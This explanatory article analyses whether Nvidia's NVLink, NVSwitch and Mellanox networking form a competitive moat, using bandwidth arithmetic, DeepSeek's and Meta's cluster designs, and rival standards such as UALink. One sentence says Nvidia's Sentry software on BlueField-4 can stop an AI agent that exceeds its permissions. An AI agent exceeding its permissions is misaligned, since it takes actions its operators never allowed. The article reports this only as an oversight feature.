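# NVLink, NVSwitch and the Mellanox acquisition as Nvidia's interconnect moat

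## Why AI clusters need two kinds of network

The American company Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run many of the largest AI models. It also sells the links between those chips. NVLink, a high-speed connection, and its switch chip, NVSwitch, join the GPUs inside one server or rack. Products from Mellanox, a networking equipment maker that Nvidia bought in 2020, connect the servers and racks to one another. China's market regulator approved the purchase with conditions, and in December 2024 it opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

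Analysts often describe these networks as a moat around Nvidia's chip business. Whether they are right depends on why AI computers need such unusual links.

### Why one model needs many GPUs

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 GB at two bytes each. Meta trained it on H100 GPUs, which Nvidia says have 80 GB of memory each. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 13 H100s can hold the parameters if a fifth of each chip's memory goes to other uses. Training requires 102, because the memory must also hold a gradient for each parameter (the correction calculated from the latest data) and some bookkeeping. To finish training in 60 days, with the chips running at 40% of peak speed, Meta would have needed far more, about 18,500.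 It reported using more than 16,000.

Engineers divide the work among the GPUs in four main ways, usually in combination, and each puts different data on the links.

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Each copy computes its own gradients, and the copies can stay identical only if they all apply the same sum of those gradients. They get this sum through an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from every GPU and gives every GPU the total.

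Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its intermediate results, or activations, to the next, so traffic runs only between neighbouring GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, which must add their partial results before the calculation can continue. This typically takes four all-reduces per layer for every batch of training data, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). In the tutorial's comparison, which uses a small model of about 128 million parameters and eight GPUs, data parallelism requires the GPUs to add up 256 MB of gradients once per update, while tensor parallelism requires them to add up 50 MB of activations every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, given the computing times the tutorial assumes.

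Expert parallelism applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). When the experts are on different GPUs, tokens must be sent to them and back. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, routes each token to eight of 256 experts. Xu and colleagues estimate that a GPU sending 512 tokens to experts elsewhere moves 117 MB in the round trip and needs a link of at least 117 GB/s to finish within a millisecond. The load is also uneven, since some experts receive more tokens than others at any given moment.

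### Bandwidth, latency and the two networks

Two measures describe a link. Bandwidth is the amount of data it moves per second. Latency is the delay before data arrive, however small the message. Xu and colleagues combine them in a simple formula for the time that a communication step takes:

time ≈ (number of rounds × latency per round) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)

Either bandwidth or fixed delays can dominate the time an all-reduce takes. When eight GPUs share the layers of Llama 3.1 405B and read a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each all-reduce makes every GPU send about 470 MB. Each GPU needs 235 GB/s of bandwidth to finish in two milliseconds, or 470 GB/s to finish in one. When the same GPUs write the answer, one token at a time, the activations for a single token come to 33 KB, which even a 50 GB/s link carries in under a microsecond. But the model has 126 layers with two all-reduces in each,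 so 252 all-reduces must run one after another before the token appears. If a token should take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that, each all-reduce has 4 to 10 microseconds. Fixed delays take up almost all of that time, so extra bandwidth would hardly help.

No single network meets these demands and also reaches thousands of machines, so builders use two. The scale-up network uses the fastest links to join the GPUs in one server or rack, so that they can work almost as one machine. The scale-out network is slower and larger, and joins servers or racks into a cluster. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) puts the bandwidth of the scale-up network at about ten times that of the scale-out network. Inside a scale-up network, every pair of GPUs also has a direct path with the same latency and bandwidth, whereas on a scale-out network both vary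 with the route and with other traffic. This variation matters in synchronised work because the slowest GPU holds up the rest.

An NVLink domain is a set of GPUs that can reach one another over NVLink without using the scale-out network. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of recent B300 GPUs with eight in each domain. Any group of nine or more GPUs working together on that cluster has to send some of its traffic over the slower scale-out network. Programmers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a domain and use the other methods between domains. Meta did this when it ran Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, with tensor parallelism within each server of eight and a pipeline between the two servers.

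Chips inside a computer ordinarily connect through PCI Express (PCIe), a general-purpose standard for processors, storage and add-in cards. By Nvidia's figures, PCIe on the H100 carries 64 GB/s in each direction, and NVLink carries 450 GB/s. (Nvidia advertises 128 and 900 GB/s, the totals for both directions.) The 470 MB all-reduce above would take more than seven milliseconds over PCIe, compared with about one over NVLink. PCIe traffic may also share its path with processors, storage and network cards, as Avesani and colleagues point out, so GPUs do not always get the full rate. The next version of PCIe is roughly twice as fast, but so is the next generation of NVLink.

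How much this slows a real model is less certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that tensor parallelism over eight GPUs runs 10 to 30 times slower on servers with only PCIe, and advises against using it across more than two GPUs on those servers. That range looks too high as a bandwidth comparison, because the guide compares NVLink's total for both directions with PCIe's speed in one. Measured the same way, the H100's NVLink bandwidth is seven times its PCIe bandwidth, though PCIe congestion could widen the gap.

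### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and gradients of two bytes each, 140 GB in all, and let eight GPUs sum them. In the crudest method each GPU sends its full set to the seven others, which comes to 980 GB per GPU. A ring all-reduce does far better. The GPUs form a circle and cut the gradients into eight chunks of 17.5 GB. At each step every GPU passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it and passes the result on at the next step. After seven steps each GPU holds one chunk of the finished sum. Seven more steps carry the finished chunks round the circle until every GPU has all eight. Each GPU has then sent 14 chunks, or 245 GB. For *n* GPUs and *M* bytes of gradients the general formula is

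data sent per GPU = 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *M*

which here gives 2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 GB. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) traces the same sequence in NCCL, the library that Nvidia supplies for communication between GPUs.

A better schedule cannot lower this figure. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem of Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce at least one participant must send that much. Under the theorem, the only way to send less is to have the network do some of the adding, which the NVSwitch chips of the H100 generation can do. Nvidia credits this and related functions with up to twice the throughput.

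If the GPUs do the adding, the least possible time depends only on the link:

| Link | Bandwidth in one direction | Least time to send 245 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.54 s |
| PCIe Gen 5 | 64 GB/s | 3.8 s |
| One 400 Gb/s network port | 50 GB/s | 4.9 s |

The last row uses the port speed of the DGX H100, Nvidia's eight-GPU server. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists that speed as 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 GB/s because a byte is eight bits. Nvidia's manual shows that the server has eight network cards for traffic between machines, one for each GPU.

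NVLink is nine times as fast as the network port, but that ratio overstates what a customer would lose. The example is artificial, since an H100 with 80 GB of memory could not hold 140 GB of gradients. More important, a well-run cluster does not send everything through the ports. The GPUs in each server first sum their gradients over NVLink, so that each GPU holds one eighth of the total. Each GPU then exchanges only its 17.5 GB with its counterparts in other servers, and the GPUs share the results within each server over NVLink. By the formula above, each GPU sends no more than 35 GB through its port, which takes 0.7 seconds. With the 0.54 seconds inside the server, the whole sum takes about 1.2 seconds of transfer time, however many servers take part. A fast scale-up network therefore makes a much slower scale-out network tolerable, at least for gradients.

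Real systems also overlap communication with computation. Training works backwards through the layers, so a GPU can send the gradients of the last layers while it computes those of earlier ones. Ideally the transfer would add no time, but in practice the two activities slow each other down, and *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) finds a gap between the ideal and actual running times. Better scheduling can close some of that gap, and the method in *Resource-aware Computation-Communication Overlap for multi-GPU ML Workloads* (2026) cut running time by up to 25.5%.

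*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from one company's production training of five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of each training step for one model and up to 55% for another. These shares limit how much a faster network could speed up training. If communication takes 20% of the time, infinitely fast links would make training 1.25 times as fast. At 55%, they would make it 2.2 times as fast, which would save a lot of money on a large cluster.

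Tensor parallelism gains less from overlapping communication with computation, because the next calculation usually needs the sum that the GPUs are still exchanging. The case for a special scale-up network therefore depends more on the traffic within layers, and on the tokens going to and from experts, than on gradients.

### The argument for a moat

In business a moat is an advantage that rivals cannot copy or buy around quickly or cheaply. Speed alone does not make one. If anyone could buy NVLink and attach it to a competitor's chip, it would be a good product and no protection for Nvidia's GPUs. The claim that it does protect them needs four premises:

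1. Large models need links faster than standard networks give.
2. Nvidia sells the best such links only with its own chips.
3. Rivals cannot soon match them.
4. Customers cannot work around them in software.

Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's senior vice president of networking, says in IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia's networking solutions give it an edge over competitive AI chip makers* that the most important part of a supercomputer is how its computing engines connect. Shainer has a commercial interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports a narrower claim, that PCIe and a single network port are both too slow for tensor parallelism on a large model at the speeds developers want.

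The word "best" matters in the second premise because proprietary scale-up links are common. Xu and colleagues class NVLink, AMD's Infinity Fabric and the links between Google's AI chips as vendor-controlled technologies. Nvidia therefore gains an advantage from NVLink only to the extent that it is better than the others.

A consortium of companies wrote the UALink standard as an open alternative to NVLink, and analysts at ABI Research expected products based on its second version in 2028 at the earliest. In December 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* that the chipmaker Marvell would build Ethernet-based switches instead of native UALink ones. This hurts UALink, but it does not show that rivals have given up on the scale-up network.

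Doubts start earliest with the fourth premise, because software can already work around some of the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs without tensor parallelism and spread each group of experts over eight servers, well beyond the reach of a single server's NVLink. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's AI networking moat is real* (2026) accepts the advantage in its headline but adds that "the lock-in debate continues". A customer who can redesign a model to suit slower links has less reason to pay for faster ones, though the redesign takes skilled engineers and may rule out some model designs.

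## How NVLink and NVSwitch work, and whether rivals can match them

Between 2016 and 2026, Nvidia raised NVLink's bandwidth almost nineteenfold, from 160 to 3,000 GB/s per GPU. The product also includes switches that connect dozens of chips into one scale-up network. Rivals have specified links of similar speed but have had more trouble bringing such switches to market.

### Lanes, links and shared memory

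The smallest unit of NVLink is a lane, a pair of wires that carries bits in one direction. A link has several lanes each way, and a GPU has several links. On the H100, each lane carries 100 gigabits per second. Each link has two lanes each way, so it carries 25 GB/s in each direction. The GPU's 18 links carry 450 GB/s in each direction, and Nvidia adds the two directions to get 900 GB/s.

According to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers*, the P100 of 2016 had four links, and each needed eight lanes in each direction because a lane carried only 20 gigabits per second. Later chips had faster lanes and fewer of them per link, which left room for more links. From the V100 to the H100, each link carried 50 GB/s in total, so the threefold rise in bandwidth between them came entirely from adding links.

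A GPU can use these links to read and write another GPU's memory. When a program on one GPU reads from an address in another's memory, the hardware fetches the data without involving the server's main processor. GPUs can also perform atomic operations on each other's memory, in which one chip reads, changes and writes a value in a single step that no other chip can interrupt. Programmers can therefore treat the memories of several GPUs much like one large memory, although reaching another GPU's memory is slower. By Nvidia's figures, its newest GPU, Rubin, gets 19.2 TB/s from its own memory and 1.5 TB/s in each direction over NVLink.

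NVLink's lead over other networks is clearer in bandwidth than in latency. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that a 64-byte message took 3.33 microseconds over NVLink and 2.8 over InfiniBand, a low-latency standard for scale-out networks, supplied mainly by Mellanox. They measured from the servers' CPUs, so transfers that the GPUs start themselves may compare differently.

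### What NVSwitch changed

Nvidia's first NVLink servers had no switch. Each of the eight P100 GPUs in a DGX-1 had four links, so it connected directly to four of the others and reached the remaining three through a neighbour.

More links help less without a switch, because each GPU must divide its bandwidth among the others. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA NVLink Explained* (2025) describes Nvidia's own comparison, based on a hypothetical group of eight H200s (a later chip with the H100's NVLink bandwidth) wired directly to one another. Each GPU would have to divide its 900 GB/s into seven connections of 128 GB/s. If only two GPUs exchanged data, they could use only the connection between them, and the other six on each GPU would stand idle. Exchanging 20 GB would take about 150 milliseconds this way, against 22 through a switch. Nvidia chose a case that favours its switch, since eight GPUs that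 all exchanged equal amounts would keep every direct connection busy. But traffic to and from experts is uneven, and in larger groups GPUs have too few links for direct wiring. Each GPU in a group of 72 would need at least 71 links, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have 18.

In 2018 Nvidia introduced NVSwitch in the DGX-2, a server with 16 V100s. The GPUs connect to switch chips instead of to one another, and the switches forward data to the destination GPU. This lets any GPU use all its links to reach any other, at 300 GB/s on the V100. When many GPUs send to the same one at once, they still have to share the links into that GPU.

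Since the H100 generation, the switches have also been able to do arithmetic, using a technology from Mellanox called SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). Each GPU sends its data about once, instead of nearly twice as in a ring all-reduce, and the switches add up the contributions and return the total to every GPU. In the earlier example of eight H100s with 140 GB of gradients, each GPU would send about 140 GB instead of 245 GB, and the minimum transfer time would fall from 0.54 to about 0.31 seconds. SHARP also eliminates the ring's 14 successive steps, which matters most for the small all-reduces needed to generate an answer, where fixed delays take up most of the time.

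Mixture-of-experts models gain less. Their experts' results must also be added up, but each sum involves only the few GPUs that handled a particular token, and the load is uneven. Zhao and colleagues consider it difficult to build a switch that handles such sums flexibly.

### From eight GPUs to a rack of 72

The table gives bandwidth in both directions together, as Nvidia does.

| Year | GPU | Links per GPU | Bandwidth per GPU | GPUs in an NVLink domain |
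|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 (Pascal) | 4 | 160 GB/s | 8 |
| 2017 | V100 (Volta) | 6 | 300 GB/s | 8, or 16 in the DGX-2 |
| 2020 | A100 (Ampere) | 12 | 600 GB/s | 8 |
| 2022 | H100 (Hopper) | 18 | 900 GB/s | 8 |
| 2024 | B200 (Blackwell) | 18 | 1,800 GB/s | 8 or 72 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 36 | 3,000 GB/s | 8 or 72 |

Nvidia has advertised larger domains than these. It offered a switch system for up to 256 H100s. *NVLink & NVLink Switch*, from the reseller Advanced HPC, reproduces an older specification that gives "up to 576" for Blackwell. Nvidia's 2026 table lists neither.

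Nvidia has also lowered its bandwidth figure for Rubin. In January 2026 it announced 3,600 GB/s, twice Blackwell's bandwidth, but it later reduced this to 3,000, two-thirds more than Blackwell's. The total for a rack of 72 fell from 260 to 216 TB/s. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that Nvidia had made the change quietly. Nvidia raised the rack's scale-out bandwidth at the same time, from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, according to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, on the Hungarian site PCWPlus. NVLink's bandwidth is now less than seven times that of Rubin's scale-out connections, down from nine times under the January figures.

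Blackwell's larger domain was arguably a bigger advance than its faster links. The NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the switches, which connect to the GPUs through copper cables. Copper uses less power than optical cable, but at these speeds it works only over short distances, so all 72 GPUs have to fit into one liquid-cooled rack. Microsoft joined 64 of these racks with InfiniBand to build a cluster of 4,608 GPUs.

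In a domain this large, one failed switch can disrupt many GPUs. Nvidia therefore designed the Vera Rubin version, which pairs Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors, so that operators can replace a switch tray while the rack is running.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek estimated how much the larger domain would speed up their V3 model. They assumed that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, which means moving about 6 MB per layer. This would take 121 microseconds over a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand port. With 61 layers and two batches taking turns, that limits the model to 67 tokens per second for each user. Blackwell's NVLink would take 6.7 microseconds, which raises the limit to about 1,200.

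Zhao and colleagues call the higher figure purely theoretical, and a real system would fall well short of it. Fixed delays of around three microseconds, like those they measured, matter a great deal when the transfer takes only 6.7 microseconds. The estimate also assumes that the GPUs compute as fast as they communicate. V3 chooses among 256 experts, so 72 GPUs could not hold them all at one per GPU.

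Published comparisons of whole racks do not settle whether rivals can match NVLink. Nvidia cites a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which a Vera Rubin rack running the DeepSeek-R1 model processed ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. Both racks have 72 GPUs, but their processors, memory and links all differ, so the test cannot show how much NVLink contributed.

Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, replaces two miles of copper cabling with a circuit board, according to notes on Andy Sun's personal website. It is expected in the second half of 2027 with a chip named Rubin Ultra and would use 600 kW per rack, according to *Blackwell vs Rubin*, a guide by the computer seller VRLA Tech. The guide calls the system NVL576, where 576 is the number of pieces of silicon. With four pieces in each GPU, the rack would have 144 GPUs by the count used in the table, twice as many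 as today. Nvidia has also announced a seventh generation of NVLink, for a scientific computing GPU due by 2028 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*).

### What slower links cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek's training of V3 is the most direct test so far of whether software can make up for slow scale-up links. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. That left 200 GB/s in each direction, of which Zhao and colleagues say a GPU can use about 160. Each GPU also had an InfiniBand port that delivered about 40 GB/s in practice. NVLink was therefore about four times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with nine times on a standard H100 at rated speeds.

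DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism in training because it was too inefficient at this speed, and changed how the model chooses experts. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the token would cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek put 32 of the 256 experts on each of eight servers and limited each token to experts on at most four of them. A token then crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink carries copies to the right GPUs inside. This at least halves the InfiniBand traffic in the worst case. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that GPUs could compute on one batch while exchanging data for another.

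With these measures, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled communication during training instead of the model's own calculations. The measures also complicated the software and restricted the model's choice of experts. Even so, Zhao and colleagues reported that the GPUs achieved about 43% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That figure somewhat overstates the GPUs' efficiency, because V3 did much of its work in a faster 8-bit format. The researchers did not train the same model on H100s, so their results don't show how much the slower links lengthened training.

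The result weakens the case for a moat. A rival's chip with a 400 GB/s link, less than half as fast as the H100's, could in principle use the same methods to train a similar model. But DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's networks. It used NVLink to forward tokens inside each server, and each server had eight InfiniBand cards, so some of the load moved from one Nvidia network to the other. Slower links also did not suit every task. DeepSeek still used tensor parallelism in some cases to produce answers faster, and Zhao and colleagues wrote of the "transformative potential of high-bandwidth scale-up networks".

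### Rival scale-up networks

UALink is the closest thing to a copy of NVLink that anyone can use. Like NVLink, it lets one chip read, write and perform atomic operations on another's memory. According to insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025), the first version runs at 200 gigabits per second per lane, the same as Blackwell's NVLink, and supports up to 1,024 chips in a domain. Version 2.0, from April 2026, lets the switches do arithmetic too. Kurtis Bowman, chairman of the UALink Consortium, said in Converge Digest's *Q&A* (2026) that this improves some workloads by 15% to 20%.

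Bowman expected switches with 256 to 512 lanes. At two lanes per GPU, one switch could connect 128 to 256 GPUs, more than an NVL72 rack holds. But two lanes carry only 50 GB/s in each direction, so each GPU would have to connect to 30 of these switches to match Rubin's 1,500 GB/s. The design is feasible, since Nvidia's racks also use many switches side by side, but it still needs a company to make and sell the switches.

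In that respect UALink is far behind. The consortium published version 2.0 before any hardware based on version 1.0 had reached the market. Bowman expected a full range of products around 2027, and Marvell has since dropped its native UALink switches. Meanwhile, Nvidia says that Vera Rubin racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. ABI Research expects products based on version 2.0 in 2028 at the earliest, when they may have to compete with the seventh generation of NVLink.

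Marvell instead chose Ethernet, which is already the most common standard for computer networks. Bowman argues that an Ethernet switch needs three to four times as much silicon as a UALink switch and therefore uses more power. Bowman is promoting UALink, and even if the figure is right, customers may prefer a less efficient switch that several established companies can supply.

Companies that design whole systems have got further than the UALink group. Google's Ironwood, an AI chip from 2025, works in groups of up to 9,216 over Google's own links, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, also from 2025, joins 384 of its Ascend chips. Both domains are much larger than Nvidia's 72, but size alone is a poor measure. Google connects each chip directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip must pass through others. An NVSwitch network gives every pair the same short path,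 which better suits the irregular traffic between experts. Huawei also uses switches, but its many optical connections increase power consumption.

Rivals can build large scale-up networks, and Google and Huawei already have. But smaller chipmakers still cannot buy one ready-made, with switches and racks, from a supplier other than Nvidia.

### NVLink Fusion

In May 2025, Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies license NVLink and build it into their chips. At the launch, The Next Platform found only two permitted uses. A company could connect its own CPU to Nvidia's GPUs, or its own AI chip to an Nvidia CPU, but it could not use NVLink to connect its own CPU to its own AI chip. xpu.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025) likewise inferred that every licensed link must have an Nvidia chip at one end.

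The offer now looks broader. Nvidia says the sixth generation can join 72 custom AI chips in one domain, where every chip can reach every other, and that future versions will support up to 1,152. (Its Fusion page still lists 3.6 TB/s per chip, a figure Nvidia has since lowered for Rubin.) Such a system needs Nvidia's switches but not its GPUs. Nvidia also encourages licensees to use its rack design and suppliers, and says data centres can then swap custom chips for Nvidia GPUs, or the reverse.

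Amazon is the most important adopter, because it designs its own AI chips and plans to use NVLink in the next one, Trainium4. Intel agreed in September 2025 to build processors with NVLink for Nvidia. Arm, whose processor designs many companies license, joined NVLink Fusion two months later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Arm joins Nvidia's NVLink Fusion ecosystem*, Arm's customers will develop processors that work with Nvidia's GPUs, and Arm itself will be able to design processors that could compete with Nvidia's own in Nvidia-based systems. Nvidia's 2026 list of partners also includes Samsung, Fujitsu, MediaTek, Marvell and the AI chip company d-Matrix, but not Qualcomm, which signed up at the launch. Amazon and Intel also belong to the UALink group, so they still have an alternative to NVLink.

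Fusion changes the second premise of the moat argument, that Nvidia sells the best links only with its own chips. For processors, the programme mostly helps Nvidia, since a customer who prefers an Intel or Arm processor can still buy Nvidia's GPUs. Custom AI chips are a greater risk. In April 2026, DIGITIMES reported concerns that Fusion could dilute demand for Nvidia's own products, and each Trainium4 that Amazon installs may take the place of an Nvidia GPU. In return, Nvidia can sell switches to a customer who might otherwise have bought none, and that customer has one less reason to invest in UALink. Nvidia still controls the network, but the network protects its GPUs less now that other companies' AI chips can join.

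## What Nvidia bought with Mellanox, and how it fares against Ethernet

Nvidia developed NVLink itself but acquired most of its scale-out business by buying Mellanox Technologies. Mellanox, based in Yokneam, Israel, sold InfiniBand equipment as well as Ethernet adapters and switches. These products face stronger competition than NVLink because scale-out networks follow open standards and several large companies know how to build them.

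### The deal

On 11 March 2019, Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox for $125 a share in cash, valuing it at about $6.9 billion. It was Nvidia's largest purchase at the time "by a wide margin" (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Nvidia agrees to acquire Mellanox in landmark $6.9B deal*, 2019). Intel had reportedly bid $6 billion in January (Dobush, *Nvidia Outbids Intel to Acquire Israeli Chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*, 2019). Press reports also named Microsoft and the chipmaker Xilinx as possible buyers.

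Nvidia's offer was 14% above Mellanox's last closing price, but the shares had already risen 66% since rumours of a sale began in October, so Nvidia paid almost 90% more than the pre-rumour price. Part of the 66% rise may reflect good results, since Mellanox's revenue grew 26% in 2018 to a record $1.1 billion. The deal valued the company at a little over six times that revenue.

In its announcement, Nvidia described the deal as a union of leaders in processing and interconnect for high-performance computing, and said it would immediately increase profit margins and cash flow. The companies already shared many customers. Fox Business' *Chipmaker Nvidia to acquire Mellanox for $6.9 billion* reported that together they helped power more than 250 of the world's top 500 supercomputers, including Summit and Sierra at the US Department of Energy.

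The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of 2019, but regulatory approval took longer. China approved the purchase in April 2020, and it closed on 27 April. In *Letter From Jensen* (2020), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff that Mellanox would become the company's networking brand and business unit. Mellanox had revenue of $429 million in its last quarter as an independent company, 40% more than a year earlier, according to StorageNewsletter.

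### How InfiniBand and RDMA work

Unlike an InfiniBand switch, an ordinary Ethernet switch drops packets (the small units into which networks divide data) when it runs out of memory to store them, and the sender has to notice the loss and send them again. The delay hardly matters for a web page, but one late packet in an all-reduce can hold up every GPU in the group.

InfiniBand prevents these losses with credits. The receiver at the end of each cable reports its free buffer space to the sender, which transmits no more than that until the receiver reports more. The buffer must be large enough to keep the cable busy while the sender waits for the next report. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre, so a round trip takes about a microsecond. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 50 KB in that time, so it needs at least that much buffer space to run at full speed.

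With credit-based flow control, packets waiting for space also block the packets behind them, so congestion at one GPU can spread back through the switches and slow traffic to other GPUs.

RDMA saves work at both ends. In ordinary networking, the operating system copies data into its own memory before sending it, and the receiving machine's processor copies it out again. With RDMA, each program registers a region of memory with its network adapter and receives a key. The receiving program gives the region's address and key to the sending program, which puts a request in a queue for its own adapter. That adapter reads the request, fetches the data and sends it. The receiving adapter checks the key and writes the data straight into the registered memory, without involving that machine's processor.

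A GPU's data are in its own memory, so without special support, software must copy them to the server's main memory before the adapter can send them, then copy them into GPU memory at the other end. GPUDirect RDMA avoids these copies by letting the adapter read and write GPU memory directly over PCIe. In the earlier example, where each GPU sent up to 35 GB of gradients through its port in 0.7 seconds, each extra copy would take about 0.55 seconds over PCIe. Software can overlap copying with sending, but the copies still use memory bandwidth.

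Nvidia and Mellanox developed GPUDirect RDMA together years before the merger, which matters for the later argument over bundling.

The adapters are called ConnectX, and most models can use either InfiniBand or Ethernet. BlueField products add general-purpose processor cores to an adapter, so it can handle storage, encryption and security without taking time from the server's main processor. Nvidia now also uses BlueField-4 to supervise AI agents. Nvidia's Sentry software runs on the chip and can stop an agent within milliseconds if it exceeds its permissions, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November call with investors. For switches, Nvidia sells the Quantum line for InfiniBand and the Spectrum line for Ethernet.

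### How Spectrum-X adapts Ethernet

Mellanox also helped bring RDMA to Ethernet, in a standard called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). RoCE networks usually avoid losing packets by having a switch signal its neighbour to pause sending when the switch's buffer is nearly full. These pauses can spread congestion, just as credits do.

Ethernet has another problem with AI traffic, which comes from how its switches choose among paths to the same destination. A switch normally applies a formula to the addresses in each packet, so that every packet in one stream takes the same path and arrives in order. The load evens out across paths when there are thousands of small streams, but AI training produces a few enormous ones, so the load can be uneven.

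Suppose eight equal streams leave a switch with eight equal paths, and the formula effectively assigns each stream to a path at random. The chance that all eight get different paths is 8!/8⁸, or about 0.24%. In nearly every case, at least two streams share a path and take twice as long or more, and the whole group of GPUs waits for them. An average of 34% of the paths, or (7/8)⁸, carry nothing.

Spectrum-X, which Nvidia launched in 2023, combines Spectrum switches with Nvidia's adapters to solve this. The switch chooses a path for each packet separately, preferring the least busy one. Packets then arrive out of order, but the receiving adapter can write each one to its proper place in memory. The switches also report how full their queues are, and the sending adapters slow down before the queues overflow. These functions need Nvidia's equipment at both ends, although the packets follow the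 Ethernet standard.

Nvidia said in 2024 that Spectrum-X sustained 95% of full throughput in xAI's 100,000-GPU Colossus cluster, and that standard Ethernet would deliver only 60%. The 60% figure is plausible for a network that assigns paths at random, since the eight streams above would use 66% of their paths on average. But large operators don't run their networks that way, so Nvidia's comparison is weak evidence of how Spectrum-X would perform against a well-tuned rival.

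The newest switches in the line, Spectrum-6, were reaching very large AI sites by August 2026, according to Nvidia. Some versions use co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light beside the switch chip instead of in a separate plug-in module. This saves power because the electrical signals travel a shorter distance. Nvidia said in November that this technology had entered volume production.

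### What the business became

| Period | Business | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2018 | Mellanox | $1.1 billion |
| January to March 2020 | Mellanox | $0.43 billion |
| August to October 2024 | Nvidia networking | about $3.1 billion |
| August to October 2025 | Nvidia networking | $8.19 billion |

The last figure comes from Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, which gives year-over-year growth of 162%. The 2024 figure is calculated from that rate. Nvidia's networking revenue in that one quarter of 2025 exceeded the price it paid for Mellanox and was 19 times Mellanox's revenue in its last independent quarter.

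That comparison overstates the acquisition's contribution, because Nvidia's networking total includes NVLink. Eberly, in *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*, attributes the growth in 2025 to NVLink as well as to Spectrum-X and InfiniBand. An NVL72 rack contains many more NVLink switches than the earlier eight-GPU servers, so networking revenue would have risen as customers moved to racks even if Nvidia had never bought Mellanox. Networking grew from about 10% of data centre revenue to 16% that year, but the published total does not break down the increase by product.

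The same caution applies to Nvidia's claim in the headline of CRN's *Nvidia Hits Record Quarterly Growth, Says It’s The ‘World’s Largest Networking Business’*. Cisco and Arista, the best-known makers of Ethernet switches, sell nothing like NVLink, so Nvidia could have the largest networking revenue in the world without leading the Ethernet switch market.

For the quarter ended 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. It told investors that networking had performed strongly. If networking had kept its 16% share, it would have brought in about $17 billion, though this figure is illustrative, not reported. The share could have risen or fallen as Nvidia began to ship Vera Rubin racks, which brought in almost $20 billion in the quarter.

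Nvidia also reports data centre sales to the largest cloud companies separately from sales to specialist AI clouds, government projects and businesses with their own data centres (Fortune, 2026). Sales to the largest clouds rose from $35.1 billion to $60.1 billion over the year, while sales to the rest nearly tripled, from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion (日本時事新聞, *エヌビディア8〜10月期、売上高2倍の1158億ドル フアン氏辞任後初の決算*, 2026). Faster growth among the second group helps Nvidia's networking business, because the largest clouds employ engineers who can design their own networks, while smaller customers have more reason to buy a complete system.

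### Competition from Ethernet

Meta has tested whether AI training needs Nvidia's scale-out network. It built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each, one with InfiniBand and the other with RDMA over Ethernet (RoCE), and tuned both until they performed equally well on its models. It trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, on the Ethernet cluster, which used Arista switches and others built to an open design. The GPUs inside each server still communicated over NVLink.

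This is stronger evidence against a moat than DeepSeek's workarounds for slow NVLink, because DeepSeek had to change its model, while Meta mostly had to adjust its network. That adjustment took skilled engineers, though, and a company without them might reasonably pay Nvidia for a network that works on delivery.

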